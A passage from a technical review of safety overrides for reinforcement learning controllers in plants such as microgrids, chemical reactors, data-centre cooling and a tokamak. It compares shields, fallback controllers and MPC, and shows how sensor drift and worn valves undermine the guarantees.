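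The shielded agents used 24 percent less fuel than this rule, with similar battery wear, and broke none of the grid's rules. An agent that chose actions at random behind the same shields performed poorly, so the saving came from learning.

The industry rule used as the baseline is cautious, however. A generator at its minimum output of 120 kW burns 40 litres an hour, so the rule uses at least 960 litres a day even when the wind could cover the whole demand. The agent is allowed to stop both generators, which probably accounts for part of the 24 percent fuel saving. A conventional rule with the same recovery check might save some of that fuel too.

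The other comparisons concern how to make an agent respect the balance between supply and demand:

- Agents that trained and ran without the recovery check, with a penalty for shortages, used more fuel and wore the battery slightly more. They still caused shortages at times.
- Lagrangian agents, whose penalty adjusts itself during training, learned to avoid shortages but burned more fuel than the shielded agents.
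- Agents that trained with the recovery check and paid a penalty for each intervention also did worse than shielded agents without a penalty. They kept the generators running for longer, which made interventions less likely.

The last result differs from what Markgraf and colleagues found on most of their tasks, where a penalty for corrections helped the agent or did little harm. When many unsafe requests led to the same corrected action, their penalty gave the agent a direction in which to adjust its requests. A generator command has only three values, so the microgrid agent may have needed little such guidance.

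This plant used less fuel with the recovery check than with the penalties that might have replaced it. The check is still conservative because it assumes the fastest changes on record at every decision, but its benefit to training outweighed that drawback. Results also varied less between seeds with the shield than without it.

The guarantee depends on a model that matches the plant exactly. In the experiment, the shield read the true state of every device and simulated the same equations as the test environment. It does not account for a generator that fails to start or a turbine that trips at full output. The training episodes began at random times in the same year of data as the test, so the agents may have trained on some of the test days. The test left out December and January. Battery wear is in arbitrary units that nobody has calibrated on a real battery. Nekoei and colleagues consider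 the problem difficult for conventional optimisation in real time, but they did not compare their agents with model predictive control (MPC). They also did not report how often the shields intervened.

### Learning on top of a working rule

Many plants already have a simple rule that keeps them within their limits. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) uses such a rule as the fallback for a simulated site that needs both heat and electricity. The site has a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, wind and solar power, a heat store and a battery. The public grid covers any shortfall in electricity, but the site has no outside source of heat, so its heat production has to match demand to within 15 percent.

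The agent sets five devices every 15 minutes. In SafeFallback, a method from Ceusters and colleagues, a priority rule takes over if the agent's action would break the heat rule. It runs the combined heat and power unit first and adds the boiler if needed. The agent then learns from two records, one of the fallback's action with the reward it earned and one of its own rejected action with an added penalty. In their other method, GiveSafe, the agent receives a penalty and must choose again until its action satisfies the rule. They compared both with OptLayer, an older method that computes the nearest permitted action.

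| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 35.5 | 100 | 146% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8 | 104.0 | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6 | 102.9 | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8 | 98.2 | 15.0% | 10.0% |

The scores are averages over five training runs, relative to the trained agent without an override. Each run lasted 15 simulated years, and the test covered one week. Differences of 2 to 4 points are therefore weak evidence that an override improves the final result. The large differences before training are more informative, because an agent that learns on a live plant has to run it while still untrained. Without an override, the agent needed almost two and a half simulated years to reach SafeFallback's starting score.

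That early score comes mostly from the priority rule, because an untrained agent proposes random actions, the check rejects most of them, and the rule runs the site instead. Fifteen years of training reduced the combined cost of energy and discomfort by about 8 percent. Ceusters and colleagues did not report the rule's performance by itself, which an operator would want to compare with the trained agent's.

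The heat rule is nominally a hard constraint, but its tolerance makes it fairly soft. With SafeFallback, the mismatch rose from 7.0 to 10.1 percent during training, because producing slightly too little heat saves money and the rule allows it. The check also relies on equipment models fitted to past data. OptLayer used simpler linear models, and its untrained agent exceeded the 15 percent limit.

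Another way to use an existing controller is to limit how much worse than it the learned one may be. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, did this for pumps that fill rooftop tanks on 75-metre buildings. Each tank holds 80 cubic metres and should stay about half full, so that water is available for a fire. A neural network decides every hour how much to pump, and saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap and clean. Risk is a score that grows with the square of the distance from half full and with the square of the energy used in that hour. At every hour of the day, the override enforces

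risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) × risk so far under the conventional controller

Yang and colleagues' override restricts the network each hour to actions that respect the bound. They prove that a fixed weighted average of the two controllers' actions cannot guarantee the bound unless the network's weight is zero.

The test used demand data for 20 buildings over a year. In the table, the risk ratio is the highest for any test day.

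| Controller | Average energy cost | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | $7,344 | 2.04 |
| Network alone | $6,169 | 6.17 |
| Network with override, λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 |
| Network with override, λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | $6,584 | 4.60 |
| MPC with a learned demand forecast | $7,008 | 6.19 |
| Tube MPC, a more cautious version | $7,640 | 3.61 |

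The override never broke its bound, but all the other learned controllers and both versions of MPC did on some days. The cost of the bound is clearer here than in the other studies. The network alone saved $1,175 compared with the conventional controller. The override kept 40 percent of that saving with λ at 0.4 and 56 percent with λ at 0.8.

The bound limits the learned controller's accumulated risk to 1.4 or 1.8 times that of the conventional controller, but it does not guarantee that the tank will never run dry. It is reassuring only if the conventional controller always leaves a wide margin. When Yang and colleagues added large random errors to the demand, the conventional controller's highest risk ratio doubled to 4.09, and the override with λ at 0.4 let the network reach 4.36. The bound held, but the risk it permits rises and falls with the conventional controller's.

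### Corrections that enforce no limit

Some methods improve an agent's actions without checking them against a limit. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, tested one on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 controls. They changed the control of a single feed valve to

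valve command = PID command + agent's correction

and disturbed the plant with a 65 percent loss of that feed. A statistical model estimates whether the plant is in a normal or an abnormal state, and the agent contributes only in abnormal ones. This reverses the Simplex arrangement.

| Controller | When the agent acts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PID alone | never | −14,942 ± 323 |
| PID plus correction | abnormal states only | −14,274 ± 350 |
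| Agent in place of PID | abnormal states only | −14,364 ± 348 |
| PID plus correction | always | −17,188 ± 662 |

The result was 4.5 percent better than with PID alone when the agent corrected the PID command only in abnormal states, and 15 percent worse when the agent was always active. It made little difference whether the agent's command was added to the PID command or replaced it, so the benefit came mainly from keeping the agent out of normal operation, where PID already worked well.

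In a simpler test with one measurement, Abbas and colleagues raised the disturbance to 70 percent, beyond anything in training. The agent alone could not restore the normal flow and scored −12.25. Combining it with the PID controller raised the score to −6.25. However, the method does not bound the sum of their two commands. The evidence comes from one valve and one type of disturbance, and the main comparison used a single training seed per controller.

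In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) corrected the actions of agents trained only on recorded data. The simulated plant, a project of Imperial College London and Shell, is a one-cubic-metre polymerisation reactor. Every 30 minutes, the agent adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, which starts the reaction. The reaction gives off heat and can run away at about 365 K.

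A second network predicts the cost of an action, meaning how far the polymer concentration and the temperature will be from their setpoints. Its structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, like a bowl with a single lowest region, so a small step downhill cannot lead towards a false minimum. The correction is one such step:

corrected action = agent's action − η × slope of the predicted cost

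Durkin and colleagues had to tune the step size η because large steps caused overshoot. An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately (an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20), but its slopes were less reliable and led to worse control.

The records came from PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) with randomly chosen gains. A score of 0 matches the worst of these controllers' 100 runs in each scenario, and a score of 100 matches the best. One agent imitated the records, and the other used offline reinforcement learning.

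| Controller | Start-up | Change to a lower polymer concentration | Change back | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Imitating agent | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitating agent, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Offline agent | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Offline agent, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak agent and hardly changed the strong one. During start-up it lowered the strong agent's mean score by 1.9 points but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, a trade that many operators would accept. Even the best agent's averages stay below 100, the score of the best PI run, so an engineer who tuned the PI controller well might do as well without an agent. However, favourable measurement noise may have raised that run's score, and Durkin and colleagues did not test its gains repeatedly.

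Keeping an agent close to what operators have done before can be unsafe. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) tested this in a standard simulation of a wastewater plant. A policy that always chose the action closest to its training data chose an unsafe one in all three groups of scenarios, because the most familiar actions were aggressive ones that left too little dissolved oxygen. Policies that certified each action before choosing it made no unsafe choices. Three groups are too few to estimate a failure rate, since zero failures in three is compatible with a true rate of up to 71 percent. When the test extended 16 steps ahead instead of 12, the certifying policies made an unsafe choice in one of the three groups.

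### Comparisons with model predictive control

MPC is the natural alternative to a shielded agent because it handles limits and optimises performance in the same calculation. The most informative comparison comes from *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026), which simulates a pressurised-water reactor that follows electricity demand. The controller adds boron or water to the coolant and must keep the balance of power between the two halves of the core within 5 percent of a reference.

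A full nonlinear MPC controller does this well, but a single calculation can take up to a minute, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it. The override simulates the network's plan for the next 30 minutes, accepts the plan if it stays within the limit, and otherwise calls the MPC controller. The network was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the override would work the same way with an agent that was.

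The tests covered 20 trained networks of each design, with 500 simulated 48-hour runs per network. Another 175 runs contained abrupt reversals of the planned power, which did not occur in training. The table shows results for the best design. Cost here means deviation from the reference, not money.

| Test | Controller | Cost relative to MPC | Runs within the limit | Plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
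| Familiar | network alone | 1.07 | 97.4% | – |
| Familiar | network with override | 1.05 | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Unfamiliar | network alone | 2.89 | 24.8% | – |
| Unfamiliar | network with override | 1.14 | 98.6% | 3.1% |

The override improved safety and performance because the MPC controller took over in difficult moments. In the familiar runs, the combination was 6.8 times faster than MPC alone, but its control was 5 percent worse. The learned controller's advantage is therefore its speed, which matters on the small computers installed in plants.

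These figures also show that the intervention rate is a poor measure of how safe the agent would be without its override. A rate of 3 percent does not mean that the agent is nearly safe alone. In the unfamiliar runs, the rate only doubled, while the share of runs that the network could complete safely by itself fell from 97 to 25 percent. The outcome depended on a few rejected plans at critical moments. In the familiar runs, different network designs had almost the same rejection rate, but the share of runs they failed without help ranged from 2.6 to 6.4 percent.

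The remaining failures matter because the researchers selected runs in which MPC alone stayed within the limit. The override checks only 30 minutes ahead and has no terminal set, which would have been too hard to compute for a model with 22 state variables. It can therefore accept a plan that leads to a state from which even the MPC controller cannot find a safe way to continue.

Other comparisons with MPC are weaker. In the water study, the MPC controllers minimised risk and ignored the price of electricity, so their higher energy costs are weak evidence of what MPC could achieve. With a more accurate demand forecast, MPC reached a risk ratio of 2.52 at a cost of $6,924, close to the shielded network with λ at 0.4. Ceusters and colleagues left MPC out of their safety study because MPC can include the limits directly. Their earlier agents had matched or outperformed a linear MPC controller,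 but without these safety rules. Durkin and colleagues cite simulations in which agents performed about as well as tuned nonlinear MPC during changes of polymer grade, but they did not run that comparison themselves.

MPC can also serve as the fallback controller rather than as an alternative to the learning agent. TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* describes how Gerold and Lucia combine a learning agent with a fast approximation of robust MPC. Their shield simulates each action and uses the MPC approximation instead if the simulation predicts a violation. The shield adjusts its safety margin to the current uncertainty to avoid unnecessary interventions when the plant is easy to predict.

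### Which overrides give a guarantee

The word "safe" covers very different promises in these studies.

| Plant | What the override guarantees | Main conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Village microgrid | every rule at every step, if the model is exact and demand and wind change no faster than on record | a cautious rule in industrial use |
| Heat and power site | heat supply within 15 percent of demand, if the fitted equipment models are accurate | none reported separately |
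| Rooftop water tanks | at most 1 + λ times the conventional controller's risk | controllers that ignore energy prices |
| Nuclear reactor | each accepted plan is safe for 30 minutes, if the model is accurate | MPC with the same objective and limit |
| Tennessee Eastman process | nothing | one PID controller |
| Polymerisation reactor | nothing | PI controllers with random gains |

Only the microgrid's override both enforces physical limits and checks that the plant can recover afterwards. The heat and power site's override checks one step at a time. This is enough only because the site's model leaves out warm-up times and limits on how fast equipment can change its output. A real boiler or heat pump has both, and would need something like the microgrid's nine-minute check.

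The reported savings are hard to compare because the baselines differ. The microgrid's 24 percent saving is relative to a rule that never stops the last generator, and the polymer agents outperformed untuned controllers. In the nuclear study, the controller used for comparison had the same objective, the same limit and an accurate model, and the learned controller saved only computing time. None of the studies measured the best result that any safe controller could achieve, so they cannot show how much performance was lost to the limits themselves and how much to an overly cautious override.

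## What running plants use

In the simulated plants, the override could use an exact or nearly exact model of the plant. Operators of real plants seldom have such a model. When they let a learning agent run equipment, they constrain it with several simpler checks, many of which already protected the plant under its conventional controller.

### Two valves on a butadiene column

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, uses a reinforcement learning agent to control two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points, using waste heat for part of its energy and steam for the rest. The operators want to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level steady, because an unsteady level harms the product. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature disrupts both. Neither the distributed control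 system (DCS) nor the plant's model-based control software could manage this, so before the agent was introduced, the operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

ENEOS deliberately chose a task that conventional control had not solved, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa. Yokogawa also supplied the agent, and the two companies gave it control in stages:

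1. The agent trained in a simulation of the column.
2. Engineers gave it past and live data from the plant and examined its proposals. Yokogawa (2022) lists their questions, which included how the agent would have responded to past problems and whether experienced operators agreed with it. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
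4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the agent moved the valves directly. Nobody had to take over in those 35 days, and all the product met its specification.
5. After a maintenance shutdown the agent resumed control. ENEOS formally adopted it in 2023, and by 2026 it had run for more than four years.

Each stage tests something that the previous one could not. Past data show how the column responded to the operators' actions, but not how it would have responded to the agent's. In the advice stage, the agent's actions reach the column only after an operator approves them, so the most surprising ones may not get through until the agent has direct control. That seems to have happened here. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the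 valves in ways they had not thought of.

### The layers around the agent

At Yokkaichi, fixed rules limit what the agent can do. The DCS's alarms and interlocks stay active, and the plant has separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. Operators can stop the agent at any time, and the companies planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa customer conference, covered by Control Global, that the agent was never the only safety barrier.

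The fixed rules do part of a shield's job, but the companies have not published a proof that the column can always recover from the states these rules allow. If the level keeps rising while both valves are within their permitted ranges, an operator or an interlock has to stop it.

The fallback is also unusual. Conventional software could not run these valves, so operators presumably adjust them by hand again when the agent is stopped. They did this about 96 times a day before 2022 and now get far less practice.

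### A 40 percent saving in steam

The agent cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole plant's steam use.

Part of the saving may come from automation in general rather than from learning. ENEOS staff point out that one person cannot operate both valves at once, while the agent can. Any controller that could coordinate the valves might have saved some steam, although the plant's earlier attempts to build one had failed.

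Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the agent coped with changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model remained in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later customer story, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the following year mainly tested the new version. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C during that year, and the companies reported no problems. The current version stays within 5 percent of the target level, and the plant's staff want to reduce this to about 2 percent.

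Yokogawa has since installed several agents of the same type at Fadhili, an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a unit that washes acidic gases out of natural gas with an amine, a chemical that the plant then regenerates with steam. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10 to 15 percent lower amine and steam use, about 5 percent lower electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. These results come from an evaluation that was still under way, and the announcement doesn't state what the agents were compared with.

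Yokogawa introduced the agents in stages, much as at Yokkaichi. The agents trained in a simulator, and according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, Yokogawa then extended their control one part of the unit at a time and left the existing interlocks in place. A fault in an early stage would therefore have affected only part of the unit.

### Google's eight safety mechanisms

In 2016, Google began using a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Operators had to enter the settings themselves and found this tiresome. By 2018, a new version was controlling the equipment directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the best permitted one to the data centre.

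The announcement lists eight safety mechanisms. Most have a counterpart among the formal methods, though none comes with a proof.

| Google's mechanism | Closest formal counterpart |
|---|---|
| Discard actions whose predicted results are uncertain | a filter's margin for model error |
| Check actions in the cloud and again at the data centre | a shield applied twice, with separate lists of limits |
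| Monitor continuously for broken limits | the decision module in Simplex, except that it acts after a breach |
| Switch automatically to a neutral state after a breach | a fallback controller |
| Make the transfer smooth | bumpless transfer |
| Keep the site's conventional rules as a backup | a fallback controller |
| Keep the cloud and the data centre in constant contact | the premise that the override runs on time |
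| Let operators take over at any time | a human fallback |

The second check runs on the data centre's own control system, so a fault in the cloud software should not disable it. Switching only after a breach gives weaker protection than Simplex, but it is acceptable if the limit is well within what the equipment can tolerate.

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings in return for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the range later.

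The tank example shows why engineers might accept such a loss. Suppose a simple rule cuts the inflow by 1 point a minute whenever the level is 90 or higher. Even with surges of 1 point a minute, the level never exceeds 99, and engineers don't have to calculate a safe set. But the agent can hold the tank steady only at 89, rather than the 99 that the exact safe set would allow, which reduces the reward by about 10 percent.

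Google has not published the corresponding figure for its data centres. The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 percent below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30 percent below it nine months later. The 2016 system had reportedly saved 40 percent. The two figures come from different periods and may not measure the same thing, so the narrower range may not explain the difference.

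### Whether Google's system was reinforcement learning

Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning" in their announcement, but Gao uses it for this work in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an interview about the company he later founded. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count the system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control.

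The best public evidence about the algorithm in Google's data centres comes from a later project, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) state that the two core algorithms are similar. Their agent learns to predict how much energy each action will use from the results of its own choices, and it updates its policy every day. This fits the usual definition of reinforcement learning, although the agent looks only 15 minutes ahead.

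The boundary between reinforcement learning and model-predictive control is blurred. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes another Google controller as reinforcement learning, even though it plans with a learned model. The safety mechanisms would work the same way under either name.

Less is known about the system's present use. In July 2022, Bloomberg's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls* reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres. Fortune (2025) quotes the head of Google Cloud as saying that the company's AI platform governs the control systems that monitor heat in its data centres. He doesn't say whether this platform developed from the 2018 system, so the eight mechanisms are best read as a description of that system rather than of current practice.

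### Choosing among 100,000 actions

Luo and colleagues give the most detailed account of an override in real buildings. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to test an agent on two chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

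The agent could adjust up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every limit on the settings themselves.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict, for each combination, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each restricted measurement will reach.
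3. Discard every combination that the networks predict will break a limit.
4. Usually choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 percent of decisions, try a promising combination whose results are less certain.
5. Send the choice to the building's own control system, which applies its safety checks and may change the action.

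For an upper limit, a combination survives step 3 if

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

with α set to 1. Suppose the water must not be warmer than 7.2 °C, and the average prediction for two combinations is 7.0 °C. If the networks' predictions for the first have a spread of 0.1 degrees, the total is 7.1 and the agent may use it. If the spread for the second is 0.3 degrees, the total is 7.3 and the agent discards it.

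This margin is fairly small. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with the same spread, an action exactly at the cut-off would break the limit about 16 percent of the time. The spread also does not include errors that all ten networks share.

The method resembles a predictive safety filter without a terminal set, because it checks the next 15 minutes but not whether the plant can stay within its limits afterwards. This was a problem when choosing how many chillers to run, because a chiller must not switch on or off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the agent would have had to predict whether the others could keep the plant within its limits for the next two hours. The engineers instead wrote fixed rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned model. The microgrid's shield handled a similar delay with a nine-minute simulation, but Luo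 and colleagues had no accurate simulator.

### Writing down a plant's limits

Formal methods start from a complete list of what must never happen. For these chiller plants, Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on the agent's settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. The agent could satisfy the first group with certainty because it chose the settings. It had to predict whether its choices would satisfy the second group, and the building managers tolerated small violations of those constraints.

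The managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to list all the rules in advance. Some rules were complicated. For example, the upper limit for one temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and some adjustable by the managers. Luo and colleagues also could not get the managers to name a penalty for each kind of violation, so the fixed penalties of constrained training would have been hard to set.

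The constraints sometimes contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Suppose, for example, that one constraint requires at least 60 litres a second through each running chiller, and another limits the shared pipe to 100. Each is reasonable alone, but two running chillers would need at least 120 litres a second, which is more than the pipe's limit. When the agent found no permitted action, it returned control to the conventional rules, and the engineers had to work out which constraints were in conflict.

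Other constraints were stricter than necessary. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the agent's decisions with the conventional controller's, and several times found that the conventional controller had taken an action the agent would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The engineers and Trane then relaxed those constraints. In these cases the override was more conservative than the controller it was supposed to improve on. A mathematically perfect shield built from the same constraints would have had the same fault.

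### When old records teach too little

The conventional controller had produced less than a year of data, and because it followed fixed rules, it rarely varied its settings. As a result, networks trained on these data often scored well on the records without using the settings, by predicting from the weather, the load and other conditions alone.

Such a network is useless as a safety check, because if it predicts the same result for every action, the filter will accept all of them or reject all of them. Luo and colleagues discovered the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. They built dozens of these tests and used the combined score to decide whether to install a new version. They also stopped training on the conventional controller's data,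 although they had about ten times as much of it as of the agent's.

When Lazic and colleagues controlled the fans and water valves on a Google server floor, a model trained on three hours of deliberate random changes led to 7 percent lower running costs than one trained on a week of ordinary records. During those three hours, an override kept every fan and valve within a range that past data had shown to be safe, and limited how much each could change in 30 seconds. The override did not directly guarantee the temperature of the servers.

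### Sensors that drift

Sensors at the chiller plants gradually lost their calibration. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 7.2 °C. A setpoint of 7.2 °C therefore produced water at 6.1 °C, colder than necessary. The agent learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which brought the water in the pipe to 7.2 °C and saved energy.

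This strategy is clever but fragile, because if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 8.3 °C until the agent adapted. Capping the setpoint at 7.2 °C would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the saving while the sensor was wrong.

Luo and colleagues also found stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and limits in different units from the measurements. Automatic checks caught many of these problems. Engineers noticed others only after the conventional controller had taken over from the agent.

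### Alternate days

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues had the agent and Trane's conventional controller run each plant on alternate days for about three months. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. The engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the comparison was fairer than one with untuned controllers.

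The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, because in hot weather and at high load the chillers ran close to their maximum and the agent had fewer choices. The savings at one site also grew during the trial, but the team could not tell whether the cause was more data, corrections to the software or cooler weather.

The comparison left out the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. This is sensible for comparing the two controllers, but it means the savings do not account for any losses from switching. An agent that often triggers its fallback would incur those losses repeatedly.

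In the trial for which Luo and colleagues show the figures, the agent met the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Requiring no violations in any run would therefore have set a stricter standard than the existing plant met, partly because the constraints covered comfort as well as safety.

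If the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the conventional controller took over automatically. Either company could also stop the agent manually, and Trane then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. The conventional controller ran the plant every other day under the alternating schedule, so a fault in it would not have stayed hidden for long.

### Thousands of decisions a second

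Unlike cooling plants, tokamaks, which confine hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research, leave no time for elaborate checks. Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company, tested an agent on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, according to an NS Energy interview with its founder and its chief technology officer. The agent reads raw magnetic measurements and sends commands to the coils a few thousand times a second. DeepMind had earlier controlled the plasma in a smaller Swiss machine.

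The controller makes 3,000 decisions a second, while the Trane agent makes one every five minutes. Each decision has to take less than a third of a millisecond, which leaves no time to compare 100,000 candidates or ask an operator. Even the ordinary barrier filter in the quadcopter study took 0.3 milliseconds on average and 7 at worst, so on the same computer it would often have missed this limit.

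More of the safety work therefore has to happen before the agent runs. Next Step Fusion trained the agent in a simulation of the machine, where the company could include instabilities and unexpected starting conditions. It checked the simulation against experimental data and another simulator, and had to convince the DIII-D team that the agent would not bring down the whole control system. An advice stage like the one at Yokkaichi is impossible at this speed. But each plasma discharge is a short experiment, so a failed one does not interrupt months of production.

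The agent completed nine discharges and, according to the company, kept control of the plasma's position even when the plasma switched between confinement modes. The company does not yet claim that the agent performs better than conventional control. The nine discharges show that the agent can run fast enough on a real machine, but they are too few to establish how often it would fail.

### What the savings are compared with

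| Installation | Reported saving | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS butadiene column | 40% of steam | operators adjusting the valves by hand | the supplier and the plant's owner |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of electricity | not stated | the supplier |
| Google data centres, 2018 | 12%, rising to about 30%, of the energy per unit of cooling | performance before AI control | the developer and owner |
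| Two Trane chiller plants | 9% and 13% of energy | a tuned conventional controller on alternate days | the developers and the supplier of the conventional controller |

The smallest savings for cooling come from the most careful comparison. The plants differ too much to attribute the smaller savings to the method of comparison alone, but a weak baseline can make an agent look better. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns data-centre operators that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to their own sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an agent Zhan and colleagues trained on recorded data saved 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from installed systems has not kept up with the development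 of algorithms.

Almost all of these figures come from companies that developed, sold or bought the agents, and they have little reason to announce a failed trial. The trial on the Darmstadt heating network, where the agent did worse than the old rules, was a university project. The published record is therefore good evidence that agents can run industrial equipment inside layers of conventional protection, but poor evidence of how often such projects succeed.

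How much performance the overrides sacrifice is also unknown, because no site reports a comparison of its agent with and without them. The Trane trials compared a constrained agent with a conventional controller, so the 9 and 13 percent gains already include any loss from overly strict limits.

The Trane agent's method offers a way to estimate that loss without switching off the protection on a working plant, which few owners would do. The agent predicts the energy use of every combination before it discards any, so engineers could record how much less energy the best discarded combination would have used than the chosen one, and which constraint ruled it out. The estimate would be rough, because the networks are least reliable for actions that the plant has never tried, but it would show which constraints are worth reviewing.

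## Faulty models and sensors, and what safety standards require

The proofs for shields, safety filters and fallback controllers assume that the measurements are accurate, the model fits the plant and the list of limits is complete. On a running plant, any of these assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. The plant can then cross its limits while the override accepts every action.

### A level sensor that reads 3 points low

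Suppose the tank's level sensor has drifted and reads 3 points low. The true level is 97 with an inflow of 2, but the sensor reads 94. The agent proposes raising the inflow to 3. The override predicts a level of 97 from the sensor reading, which is the ceiling for that inflow, so it accepts the proposal.

| Minute | Inflow | Reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 94 | 97 |
| 1 | 3 | 97 | 100 |
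| 2 | 2 | 99 | 102 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 103 |

After one minute the tank is at level 100 with an inflow of 3, and a violation can no longer be avoided. The override then makes the strongest cut every minute, but the level still reaches 103. If the agent's reward also comes from the sensor reading, the agent will hold the reading at 100 while the tank stays at 103, and the plant's records will show no violation.

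Comparing each reading with the model's prediction can expose a stuck sensor but not a constant offset. The error is the same before and after every move, so the reading changes by exactly the predicted amount. Slow drift is almost as hard to detect. A sensor that loses 3 points over a month drifts by 0.00007 points a minute, far less than ordinary measurement noise. Engineers could add up the measured flows over a longer period and compare the total with the change in level, but an error of only 0.01 points a minute in the flow measurement grows to 14 points in a day.

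The override can instead lower every ceiling by the largest expected error. With a margin of 3 points, the agent can hold the reading no higher than 97, which reduces the reward by 3 percent whenever the sensor is accurate. More frequent calibration justifies a smaller margin.

### Worn valves and late commands

The tank's safe set also depends on how fast the valve closes. The override accepts a level of 97 with an inflow of 3. The table shows how high the level rises from that state when the plant no longer matches the model.

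| Condition of the plant | Further rise | Peak level |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 2 + 1 = 3 | 100 |
| Deposits have narrowed the tank by a tenth | 3.3 | 100.3 |
| The worn valve needs two minutes for each step | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 103 |
| The first cut arrives a minute late | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 103 |
| The valve is worn and the first cut is late | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 106 |

With only the worn valve or only the late command, the level stays 2 points below the brim, but with both, the tank overflows. An engineer who examines one fault at a time would miss this.

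If commands always arrive exactly one minute late, the override can predict the state in which each one will take effect, so the delay does not reduce performance in a tank without surges. An unpredictable delay of up to a minute is worse for performance, because the override has to allow for an extra minute of unchanged inflow. This lowers the ceilings by as much as surges of 1 point a minute do.

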